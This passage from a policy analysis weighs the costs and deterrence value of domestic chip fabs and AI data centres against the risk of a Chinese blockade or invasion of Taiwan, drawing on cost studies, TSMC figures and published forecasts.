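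The same tactic could probably work against a domestic cloud. If the cloud needs many customers to cover its costs, a foreign government could persuade the largest ones to leave and let the rest follow. The model assumes that the target's government does nothing beforehand to prevent this. A real government could sign long contracts with the cloud or require its ministries to use it.

### How capacity can pay off when nothing happens

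A hypothetical example shows how this kind of benefit differs from insurance. Suppose a supplier country can cut off a buyer country's chips, which would cost the buyer $10 billion. The supplier can therefore demand a concession that costs the buyer up to $10 billion, and we assume the concession is worth the same amount to the supplier. Making the threat costs the supplier $2 billion even if the buyer gives in, because other customers worry and start ordering elsewhere.

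| Buyer's domestic capacity | Cost to buyer of a cut-off | Supplier's gain from threatening | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $8 billion | Supplier threatens, buyer concedes $10 billion |
| Partial | $4 billion | $2 billion | Supplier threatens, buyer concedes $4 billion |
| Strong | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | Supplier makes no threat |

No cut-off occurs in any of the three cases, so counting only the losses avoided in actual disruptions would value the capacity at zero. But if the supplier has a reason to make a demand once every five years on average, a buyer without capacity makes concessions that cost it an average of $2 billion a year. Strong capacity saves all of that, so it is worth buying at any premium below $2 billion a year. Partial capacity saves $1.2 billion a year, even though the supplier still makes threats.

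This deterrence value is separate from the insurance value, and the break-even test can include both:

p × L × m + q × D > c.

The new terms are q, the yearly chance that a supplier would make a demand if the country had no capacity, and D, the cost of the concessions that the capacity would prevent. The first part of the formula should then count only disruptions that happen anyway, such as those caused by a war or an earthquake.

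Estimating q is harder than estimating p because a blockade is public, but a government may make a threat in private, and a buyer that expects a threat may give in before anyone makes it. A government that wants to justify a fab on these grounds should at least be able to say who would threaten it and what they would want.

The supplier also has to believe that the alternative would work. A data centre where ministries already run open-weight models is more convincing than a plan to build one. A plan might even lead the supplier to make its threat sooner, because it will have less leverage once the data centre opens.

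### The silicon shield

The second claim needs different evidence, because an invader may want territory more than trade. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) credits the journalist Craig Addison with the phrase "silicon shield" for the argument that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, notes that Taiwan's leaders sometimes make this argument.

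The claim has two parts, either of which could be wrong on its own. The first is that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan because it would lose chips that its industries need, and the second is that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs those chips too.

China depended heavily on foreign chips in 2020, when domestic production supplied only 6% of the semiconductors it used, according to a figure cited in *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021). But China has been building more fabs, and Washington has stopped Taiwan from selling it some of the best chips. In 2020 TSMC ended its business with Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, then its second-largest customer (Templeman and Mastro, in Diamond, Ellis and Schell's *Silicon Triangle*). The threat of losing chips it already cannot buy gives China no reason to avoid war, so export controls probably weaken the deterrent effect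 of its dependence on Taiwan's chips, although China still has a great deal of other trade to lose.

Economic loss may also matter too little to Beijing for the shield to work. Defense Priorities points out that China's leaders place a very high value on gaining control of Taiwan. McKinney and Harris quote *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book from the Chinese military, which calls Taiwan a "core interest" that leaves no "room to maneuver". The book is evidence of the military's official doctrine, but it does not show how China's leaders would weigh the island against the loss of its chips.

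The long peace across the Taiwan Strait is also weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry deters China. In *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), McKinney and Harris write that several things once held Beijing back, including its inability to conquer the island quickly. If China could not have won, it would not have invaded, whether or not Taiwan made chips.

A country can also lose its technological lead, which makes that lead an unreliable basis for national survival. *There is no such thing as a "silicon shield"* (2025), an opinion piece in the Taipei Times, raises the question of what would happen to Taiwan if its technology became obsolete or another technology became more important.

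In *Fab-ricating Friends*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Hsu (2026) tested the related idea that countries that depend on Taiwan's chips side with the American bloc at the United Nations. Hsu compared chip imports with diplomatic alignment from 2003 to 2024. Countries that relied more on Taiwanese chips sided with the bloc more often, but this reflected lasting differences between countries. When a country's dependence increased, its alignment with the bloc did not rise, and in the most reliable estimates it fell.

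The thesis tests votes, not wars, so chips might still make an invasion costlier. As an explanation, it cites interviews and official statements suggesting that Taiwan deliberately avoids using its chips to pressure other countries. This fits the theory of coercion, in which dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier is willing to threaten a cut-off.

### Making the fabs useless to an invader

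McKinney and Harris proposed turning the shield into an explicit threat. Their article, published by the US Army War College, assumes that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that the Chinese military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. A single anonymous source is weak support for such precise figures, but the proposal doesn't depend on them.

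McKinney and Harris argue that if Taiwan's defenders can no longer be sure of stopping an invasion, they should make the island not worth taking. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial. The "broken nest" strategy is named after a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities as soon as an invasion began, perhaps with an automatic mechanism. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers and prepare sanctions on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at fabs on the mainland.

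Besides chips, the package includes armed and civil resistance on the island and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. Deterrence also depends on how tolerable China finds the existing situation, so Washington would restate that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris write that none of the punishments would be enough alone.

They take seriously the objection that China might invade whatever the consequences. They answer that Beijing has other aims, including economic growth, stability at home and modernisation targets for 2035 and 2049, and that the punishments would prevent it from achieving these. As evidence that Chinese leaders weigh such trade-offs, they cite Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back then because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. The remark shows that Mao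 was willing to wait, but it doesn't show that the loss of chip factories would stop a leader who had already decided to act.

McKinney and Harris admit that making the threat credible is the hardest part. Taiwan would have to convince Beijing that it would destroy its most valuable industry at the start of a war, when its people would still hope to win and rebuild. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines during the Second World War as part of a wider strategy to deter Germany. Germany did not invade, but it might have had other reasons.

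The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* opposes the proposal on practical grounds. It argues that destroying TSMC would harm Taiwan's own defence, because Taiwan's missiles need advanced chips, and that an embargo on chip sales to China would work better. An embargo would also leave the fabs standing if the invasion failed.

Demolishing Taiwan's fabs may add little to deterrence. A captured fab would soon need foreign materials, spare parts and software, as well as engineers willing to work for the invader. If America, Japan and the Netherlands withheld what they supply, the fab would probably stop making leading-edge chips even if it were left intact. Demolishing it would make the loss permanent, for Taiwan and its customers as much as for China.

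The more chips the United States can make at home, the better it can withstand the loss of Taiwan's fabs, and the more credible its support for destroying them becomes. But greater domestic production might also make Taiwan doubt that the United States would still fight to protect those fabs.

### Whether American fabs weaken America's reason to defend Taiwan

By June 2026 TSMC had committed $165 billion to six fabs in Arizona. One was operating and another was due to open that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The obvious worry in Taiwan is that the United States would have less reason to protect the island if it had its own supply of chips.

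In 2024, the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh, the former TSMC vice president Burn Lin and Chintay Shih argued in The Jordan Times' *How America's CHIPS Act hurts Taiwan* that American subsidies could weaken TSMC. They thought the subsidies would distract its managers from innovation and draw investment away from Taiwan, and that TSMC might then lose its lead to another company. A weaker TSMC would weaken Taiwan's economy and security, which would harm American security more than the extra fabs improved it. They recommended that Washington commit itself to defending Taiwan and support fabs in countries such as Japan, which has more workers with manufacturing skills.

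TSMC has kept its lead so far, and its share of foundry revenue reached a record in 2026. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in June 2026 that Taiwan's chip industry was having its best years ever and that anyone who thought America was hollowing it out had not visited Taiwan's chip-making cities lately (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). But an AI boom could hide the kind of damage that Hsieh, Lin and Shih predicted, and most of the Arizona fabs have yet to open.

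Taiwan also tries to protect its position by keeping its newest manufacturing processes at home. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Taiwan should move half its leading chip production to the United States. Asia Times reported that Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her negotiators had made no such commitment and would not agree to one. The newspaper linked her answer to the public's belief in the shield.

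This policy reduces what the Americans get for their money. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* points out that the whole case for building fabs in America would be weaker if TSMC made its most advanced chips only in Taiwan. TSMC has made some concessions, for instance by upgrading its first Arizona fab from a 5-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. Taiwan's public may be willing to bear economic costs to keep the lead. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024) reports a survey experiment in Taiwan in which people became more willing to bear such costs when they faced competition from an adversary.

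Lyle Goldstein thinks the fabs will have the opposite effect on Washington. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, November 2026), he cites a report that TSMC's plans had grown to ten plants and $250 billion. That much investment gives the United States a larger economic stake in Taiwan's safety, and Goldstein fears it could help draw the US into a war with a nuclear power. He welcomes the fabs but compares the investment to a bribe, and he argues that protecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan is not a reason to fight.

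Others approve of the same effect. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that the United States has more reason to prevent a disruption once Taiwanese production is part of its own economy. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit.

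Templeman and Mastro think that both sides overstate the importance of chips. They write that American interests in Taiwan are older than its chip industry and will outlast any arrangement of supply chains. If they are right, moving some fabs should only slightly raise or lower Washington's willingness to fight.

The fabs' effect on the shield probably depends on how much they still rely on Taiwan. David Feith, a former White House official, said at the forum Fan reported on that the United States would depend heavily on Taiwanese hardware for many years. America has more reason to keep Taiwan's factories running if the fabs rely on Taiwan for packaging than if they have their own packaging, materials and engineers.

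However, the self-sufficient fab is also much better insurance, because it could keep supplying AI chips during a blockade. The United States therefore faces a trade-off that it can postpone only while its fabs remain incomplete.

### What American voters think

Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao (2025), in *Chips and democracy*, ran two survey experiments in the United States to test whether people were more willing to defend a country if it was a democracy or made advanced chips. They ran one during a severe chip shortage and the other after supply had stabilised. Democracy had the more consistent effect. Making advanced chips raised support significantly during the shortage, but the effect was smaller after supply had stabilised. Support also rose if the country had built advanced chip plants in the United States.

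The last finding supports Goldstein's prediction that investment creates attachment, although Lin and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been rewarding a fair partner more than protecting a supplier. The experiments also suggest, however, that a shortage caused by a blockade might make Americans keener to defend Taiwan, so domestic fabs that relieved the shortage could reduce that support. They do not show which effect would be larger in a real war.

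Ordinary polls on defending Taiwan disagree. In a Reagan Foundation survey from June 2025, 75% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported sending American troops, and overall support was as high as 78% when the pollsters gave reasons for defending the island (Taipei Times, 2025). A few months later, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that the American public opposed sending troops. Polls this inconsistent are a poor guide to what a president would do, let alone to how much a new fab in Arizona would affect the decision.

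There is little evidence on the most important question, which is how chip supply would affect leaders' decisions about war over Taiwan. A poll of Americans measures the views of voters, who do not make that decision, and it cannot show how Chinese leaders value chips. RAND's tabletop exercise produced conclusions about how to respond after Taiwan's supply was lost, not about whether the prospect of losing it would deter Beijing.

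### How much a small change in the odds would matter

Even a small effect on the chance of war could determine whether the fabs are worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a disruption has a 2% chance each year and costs $1,000 billion, and the fabs avoid 10% of that loss for a premium of $5 billion a year. If the chance stays at 2%, the fabs reduce the expected loss from $20 billion a year to $18 billion, a saving smaller than the premium.

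| Yearly chance of disruption once the fabs exist | Expected loss per year | Saving compared with no fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67% | $15.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2.00% | $18.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2.22% | $20.0 billion | None |

The fabs would save nothing if they raised the chance of war by about 0.22 percentage points, and would earn back their whole premium if they lowered it by a third of a point. Nobody can measure a fab's effect on the chance of war that precisely, and the arguments above imply effects in opposite directions. An American government that claims its fabs deter war should therefore present that claim as a judgement, separate from the insurance calculation.

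Most other governments can treat the chance of war as fixed, because a fab in Germany or a data centre in Britain is unlikely to change whether China attacks Taiwan or whether the United States defends it. For them, the deterrence value of domestic capacity comes mainly from helping them resist threats to cut off supplies or services. If they fear losing access to an American cloud, a data centre under domestic control may help more than a fab.

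## Cost studies: what domestic chips and data centres add to the bill

Estimates of how much more a chip costs to make in Arizona than in Taiwan run from under 10% to over 100%. Nearly all concern one company, TSMC, and they differ mainly because they compare different things.

### What an American chip costs

The industry executives who told Mickle that American chips cost over 25% more blamed materials, labour and permits. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, gave a lower figure in July 2025, "more than 5% but less than 20%", according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). Su's range is probably the better guide to current prices, because AMD was about to receive its first Arizona chips. But the price buyers pay includes whatever profit TSMC decides to take, as well as production costs. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that its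 wafer prices depend on where the wafers are made, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

*TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), by the analysis firm TechInsights, uses a model that goes down to individual machines and process steps. It estimates that processing a wafer costs just under 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. American labour costs roughly three times as much, but this can add only about four percentage points, because fabs are so automated that labour makes up less than 2% of the total. Equipment accounts for well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, which limits how much the total can differ between countries.

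A reader then objected that the same model showed an Arizona wafer costing more than twice as much. Hutcheson (2025), in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump’s Tariff Day impact*, replied that the 10% figure compares two hypothetical fabs of the same size, built at the same time with the same equipment, while the higher figure compares Arizona with a fab that TSMC already runs in Tainan. Companies record the price of a machine as a cost spread over several years, which is called depreciation. After that, a machine still in use adds no depreciation to the recorded cost of a wafer, and TSMC has already written off much of its early spending in Tainan.

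Differences in scale widen the gap further. Depreciation per wafer is about four times as high in the United States, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Zuhair summarises in *TSMC's U.S. Expansion Crushes the Company's Chip Margins*. If a fab makes a quarter as many wafers, each wafer has to cover four times as much of the cost of the fab's building and machinery.

Some of a fab's costs depend on local permitting and suppliers. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones and that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no plant in Arizona. In 2025 a fault at a contractor's gas plant sent impure gas into the Arizona fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. A cost model that assumes two identical fabs would not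 include this kind of loss.

TSMC opened a fab in Washington state in the 1990s and needed four years to get it running normally. Even then, profit margins there were 20–25% lower than in Taiwan on identical products.

American tariffs can also raise the cost of American chips. Hutcheson calculated that the tariffs announced in April 2025 would raise the price of the newest type of lithography machine from $500 million to $604 million, or 21%. If all equipment prices rose by as much, a wafer would cost about 14% more, since equipment accounts for about two-thirds of a wafer's cost. Hutcheson expected the tariffs to bring the cost gap with Taiwan close to 25%.

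### What TSMC tells its investors

TSMC reports how much its foreign fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company forecast a reduction of 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and 3 to 4 later. By October it expected the 2026 reduction to be just under 2 points because of its size and cost savings, but it still expected 3 to 4 points within a few years as more American fabs start up. The October figures come from a Chinese transcript published by 张, in *台积电法说会*.

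The two-point figure looks small because it spreads the extra cost over everything TSMC sells, and most of that comes from Taiwan. Suppose foreign fabs bring in 5% of revenue and keep 20 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, while the Taiwanese fabs keep 60. The company's margin then falls by only 2 points, even though production abroad costs twice as much (80 cents against 40).

The Arizona figure also includes costs that TSMC would have faced had it built the same fab in Taiwan. TSMC expects its newest process, which it is introducing there, to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026.

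| Source | What the figure compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry executives, in Mickle | Price of American and Taiwanese chips | Over 25% higher |
| Lisa Su, in Bloomberg | Price AMD pays for similar chips | 5–20% higher |
| TechInsights | Wafer cost at two identical new fabs | Just under 10% higher |
| Hutcheson | Wafer cost at a new American fab and an older Taiwanese one | Over 100% higher |
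| TSMC, in 张 | TSMC's gross margin in 2026 with and without the burden of its foreign fabs | Nearly 2 points lower |

Which of these figures a government should use depends on what TSMC would have done otherwise. TSMC is short of capacity and is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, so the realistic alternative to a new fab in Arizona is a new fab in Taiwan. That makes the 10% figure the right starting point, with something added for start-up problems and distant suppliers. The premium would be large if TSMC had idle machines in Taiwan, because it could have made the same wafers there for little more than the cost of materials, power and labour.

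### From a percentage to a yearly premium

The yearly premium is the gap multiplied by what a year's chips would have cost abroad. For $20 billion of chips at foreign prices, a 25% gap means a premium of $5 billion a year, and a 10% gap means $2 billion. A bill at American prices already includes the gap, so with a 25% gap, the premium in a $25 billion American bill is $5 billion, not $6.25 billion.

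TSMC's American output is still much smaller than $20 billion. Its Arizona subsidiary had revenue of NT$66.8 billion (about $2.15 billion) in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report. Operating profit was NT$5.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The premium for American production depends on how much more the same wafers would have earned if TSMC had made them in Taiwan. Some observers take the Arizona profit as proof that American production isn't expensive, but the profit alone doesn't show that difference.

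A rough estimate for 2025 needs several assumptions:

- TSMC's Arizona fab stands for all American leading-edge output. This leaves out Intel, which has long made its chips in the United States.
- The subsidiary's revenue reflects what customers paid. It may in fact record sales to its parent company at internal prices.
- Customers paid 10% more than they would have for Taiwanese wafers, a figure within Su's range.
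- The same wafers would have earned an operating margin of 50% in Taiwan. The whole company's gross margin was 59.9% in 2025, according to TSMC (2026), and overheads took roughly another tenth of revenue.
- American taxpayers paid for a quarter of a $20 billion fab through the CHIPS Act tax credit. The estimate spreads this over ten years, leaves out grants and assumes that Taiwan would have given no equivalent help. It also assumes that TSMC's accounts show the cost of the fab after the credit.

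| Who pays | Calculation | Premium in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buyers | $2.15 billion paid, against $1.95 billion at Taiwanese prices | $0.2 billion |
| TSMC's shareholders | $0.98 billion profit in Taiwan, against $0.17 billion in Arizona | $0.8 billion |
| American taxpayers | $5 billion over ten years | $0.5 billion |
| Total | | $1.5 billion |

The $1.5 billion total is about three-quarters of what the same chips would have cost to buy from Taiwan. This premium is far larger than any buyer describes because the table compares a fab in its first full year of volume production with the average of TSMC's business. If the alternative was an identical new fab in Taiwan, TechInsights' 10% figure implies a premium of only about $0.1 billion. The true premium for 2025 probably lies between these two amounts, so $1.5 billion is best treated as a ceiling.

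TSMC's margin figures provide a partial check on the shareholders' part. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older chips, had an operating loss of NT$14.2 billion in 2025. If that fab is also measured against a 50% margin, the two fabs together fall short by about $1.5 billion, or 1.2% of TSMC's $122 billion revenue. TSMC had projected that foreign fabs would lower its margin by 1 to 2 percentage points that year, according to Taiwan News.

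The ceiling is higher for 2026 because TSMC expects revenue to grow by about 44%, to roughly $176 billion. At that revenue, a 2-point reduction in margin from all its foreign fabs comes to $3.5 billion. If Arizona accounts for just over half of this, as in the 2025 estimate, TSMC's shareholders bear about $1.9 billion of Arizona's cost. Adding the shares paid by buyers and taxpayers would bring the Arizona total to at least $2.6 billion. If the margin reduction reaches 3 to 4 points, the foreign fabs together will cost shareholders $5 billion to $7 billion a year, even if revenue grows no further.

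But the extra cost per wafer may be falling. TSMC booked about NT$31.5 billion of income from Arizona in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce, almost twice the subsidiary's net profit for all of 2025. Analysts expect depreciation to rise again as the next fabs open, though. TSMC now plans to invest a total of $265 billion in Arizona, so the extra cost will depend much more on the fabs still to open than on the one now running.

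### Real costs and transfers

A subsidy can be larger or smaller than the extra cost of producing at home. Suppose an American fab costs $4 billion more than a Taiwanese one over its lifetime, and the government pays $6 billion to have it built. Four billion dollars covers extra labour, materials and construction, which the economy could have used for something else. The other $2 billion is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. The country loses that money if the shareholders are foreign, but if they are American, the transfer's only cost to the country is the economic damage done by raising the tax.

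In the 2025 estimate, TSMC's shareholders pay more than half of the premium. To the extent that they live abroad, the United States does not pay for that part of its insurance. That may change, because TSMC can raise its prices for wafers made in America or ask for more help with the next fab.

Cost per job, a popular measure for judging chip subsidies, doesn't show how much more it costs to make chips domestically. Gary Hufbauer and Megan Hogan of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that each job created by the CHIPS Act would cost taxpayers about $185,000 a year, twice the average salary in the industry. They expected about 93,000 construction jobs and 43,000 permanent ones, according to ABC News' *Biden's big semiconductor law will ramp up US chip production*.

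That is a strong objection to the law as a jobs programme, but it has little bearing on the law as insurance, because a fab protects a country by making chips, however many people it employs. If TSMC made the same chips in Arizona with half the staff, the subsidy per job would double and the protection would stay the same. Hufbauer and Hogan's more relevant criticism is that more production "might not provide the best security for the money" and that Congress did not consider alternatives.

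### Making everything at home

All these figures are for a country that makes some of its chips and imports the rest. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that if every region made all its own chips, the world would need at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and chip prices would rise by 35% to 65%.

A price rise of that size would add $7 billion to $13 billion a year to the cost of $20 billion of chips. Chipmakers would presumably recover the upfront trillion through higher prices, so it should not be added to this figure in full. Self-sufficiency costs more per chip than partial domestic supply because each region would have to duplicate every stage of production, including those it is worst at, and would lose the savings from supplying the whole world.

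The estimate predates the AI boom, and building the same independence today would probably cost more. TSMC's Arizona plan alone amounts to more than a quarter of the 2021 figure, although the plan counts all investment, while the trillion counted only what regions would have to spend beyond their normal investment. The association also had an interest in the result, since it represents companies that sell worldwide and the same study recommended government incentives for American fabs. The price range is still a useful warning against applying a 10% gap to a plan for complete independence.

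### What a domestic data centre costs

A data centre's location affects its costs much less. Chips and servers make up about 80% of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices around the world. If land, construction and cooling cost 20% more in one country than in another, the whole project costs only about 4% more.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. They calculated its life-cycle value, which is its worth to its owner over twelve years, and then changed one condition at a time. The American data centre is worth about $10 billion.

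| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | $60 million |

The delay costs the most because a data centre of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Electricity is a small expense, at less than 5% of revenue in the model's main scenario. The tax incentives matter to an investor, but they are a transfer, so they should not count as a saving for the country.

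Speed largely explains the countries' ranking. The United Arab Emirates comes first, at about 22 months from approval to operation. The United States takes two months longer and comes second, followed by Finland, Canada and India. India has much lower construction and labour costs than the United States, but its slower timelines outweigh those savings. South Korea takes about 40 months, and Germany, the slowest of the ten, comes last. If each month of delay cost as much as it does in the United States, Germany's extra 18 months would cost roughly $800 million, and Britain's extra 10 months about $450 million.

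Building the data centre in a country with Germany's delay and electricity at twice the American price would reduce its value by about $1.3 billion. Spread over twelve years, that is a little over $100 million a year before interest, or between 4% and 5% of what the data centre could earn in its first full year. This is an investor's loss rather than a pure resource cost, but it suggests that running AI at home often costs only a few per cent more than running it in the United States.

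War can quickly remove the Gulf's advantage. The main scenario, which leaves out the conflict with Iran, puts the Emirates 3.5% ahead of the United States. With a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment, the Emirates fall 1.7% behind. In a longer war with a full year's delay, they fall 7.8% behind. A European government comparing a domestic data centre with a cheaper one in the Gulf should therefore treat the saving as uncertain.

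Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that their model depends on many debatable assumptions and that its trends are more reliable than its exact figures. The model also assumes that the data centre finds customers, which matters more than any of the costs in the table. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the data centre's value by about 8.5%. If the same holds in reverse, a data centre that sells 10% less computing time loses about 17% of its value, as much as it would from opening three years late. A small country that builds more capacity than its companies and ministries can use may pay far more for idle machines than for its expensive electricity.

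### Why spare AI chips are expensive insurance

AI data centres are badly suited to being held in reserve the way governments hold oil. Operators replace the chips every few years anyway, mainly because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, so leaving them switched off barely extends their useful life. It also saves little money, because depreciation of chips and servers costs about seven times as much per year as electricity, according to an estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

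Suppose, using invented figures, that a reserve data centre costs $4 billion, with $3.2 billion spent on chips and servers that last four years and $0.8 billion on a building and power equipment that last twenty. Spread over those lifetimes, the chips and servers cost $800 million a year and the building and power equipment $40 million. If the data centre stands idle in normal years, the whole $840 million is an insurance premium. If paying customers use it and it costs 5% more than a foreign one, the premium is about $40 million a year, or about a twentieth as much.

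Governments that want protection from a cloud shutdown therefore have good reason to keep their domestic data centres busy and arrange for hospitals and ministries to take priority in an emergency. Customers who lose their place would be worse off, but only while the emergency lasts.

A cheaper kind of reserve is an empty building with a working grid connection. It avoids the long wait for power and leaves out the chips, which go out of date. It would help a country whose own data centres had been bombed, provided the country could still buy chips, which might be impossible during a blockade of Taiwan.

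## Forecasts and intelligence assessments: how likely a disruption is

In the invented example, the yearly chance of disruption was 2%, and the fabs would break even if it were 5%. Published forecasts of a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan range from below 5% to above it, partly because forecasters have answered different questions over different periods.

### From a forecast to a yearly chance

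Most forecasts give the chance that something happens at least once before a certain date. Call this chance P and the number of years T. If every year is equally risky, the yearly chance h is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 40% chance of a disruption over four years leaves a 60% chance of none. Each year then has about an 88% chance of passing without one, because 0.88⁴ is about 0.60, so h, the annual chance of a disruption, is about 12%. Dividing 40% by four would give 10%, which is too low. The error shrinks when the chance is small, so 12% over two years is about 6% a year by either method.

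The risk of a disruption often varies from year to year, though. US officials see less danger over Taiwan before 2028 than after, and a fab ordered today would probably open after 2028. Its value as insurance depends on the chance of a disruption during the years it is running.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, China would claim the right to inspect ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan and would turn some back. In a blockade, it would try to stop nearly all traffic. In an invasion, it would land troops. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes a quarantine lasting several weeks in which American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. Chips might keep leaving Taiwan throughout, but Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks under a full blockade.

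The break-even test therefore needs a separate p, L and m for each event. Suppose a quarantine has a 6% yearly chance and costs $50 billion, while a war has a 1% yearly chance and costs $1,000 billion (all invented figures). The expected loss is $3 billion plus $10 billion, or $13 billion a year. Someone who adds the two chances and multiplies by the cost of the war gets $70 billion, which is far too high.

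The events also overlap. An invasion would probably include a blockade, and a quarantine could grow into one, so each crisis should count once, at its most severe stage.

Experts largely agree that a blockade of Taiwan is more likely than an invasion. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviews a decade of forecasts and scenarios, in which every author who compared the two thought a blockade more likely. Lin, Hart and colleagues surveyed American and Taiwanese specialists for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and most considered a quarantine or blockade more likely than an invasion within five years.

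Bloomberg Economics ranks five scenarios over five years. It considers heightened tension the most likely, gives war and total blockade a low probability, doubts that the status quo will hold and calls a lasting peace highly unlikely. It gives no percentages, so "low" could mean 1% or 10%, and the insurance value of a fab would be ten times higher at 10%.

### American intelligence

In their yearly threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders then had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had set no date for unification, according to Focus Taiwan. They expected China to keep creating the conditions for unification in 2026 without going to war. The director of national intelligence, Gabbard (2026), gave no probability in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI on 2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, where she told senators that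 China was building the ability to seize Taiwan by force but probably preferred a peaceful route.

*U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) contrasts this with a widespread reading of remarks by William Burns, then director of the CIA, in February 2023. Burns said Xi Jinping had ordered his military to be ready to invade by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to attack. Many people still took 2027 as a date for war.

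In October 2026, four people familiar with US thinking, two of them serving officials, told Reuters that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely (The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026)). An anti-corruption campaign has left China's top military commission with only two active members, down from seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. One official expects 2028 to become tense ("pretty sporty") if the governing party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins again.

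*Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (March 2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reaches a similar view and expects no attack in 2028 either. Its forecast depends partly on Taiwan's opposition leader, Cheng Li-wun, who favours closer ties with the mainland, but ICDS acknowledges that Cheng might not become a candidate.

Intelligence agencies have secret information that other forecasters lack, so their judgement about 2027 deserves considerable weight. According to Taipei Times' *US report says China not planning 2027 Taiwan invasion plan* (2026), Beijing's decision would depend on its military's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. All three can change within a few years, so the judgement is a much weaker guide to the 2030s. It also covers only an invasion and doesn't rule out a quarantine or blockade.

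Politics may also affect the assessment. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* cites concerns, reported by The Economist, that American intelligence has become too politicised. President Trump has played down the risk of an invasion during his term, which gives officials some reason not to contradict him.

### Forecasting sites

Several websites collect numerical forecasts from volunteers and average them. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is the best-known question about an invasion of Taiwan. It was posted on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points. By November 2025 it had 886 forecasters, who put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 10%.

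Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?* (2023) had only 90 forecasters. They gave a 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, ran a rolling question on whether China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. In mid-December 2025, the consensus probability in its *Forecasted Questions* was 1%.

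| Event | Date of forecast | Period | Chance over the period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion (Metaculus) | November 2025 | Before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan (Metaculus) | November 2025 | Before 2030 | 13% | 3% |
| Full-scale blockade (Metaculus) | November 2025 | Before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Full-scale blockade (Metaculus) | November 2025 | Before 2035 | 70% | 12% |
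| Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island (RAND) | December 2025 | Six months | 1% | 2% |
| Clash killing two or more (Good Judgment Open) | January 2026 | Before October 2026 | 16% | 21% |
| Full-scale invasion (Manifold) | May 2026 | Before 2030 | 32% | 10% |
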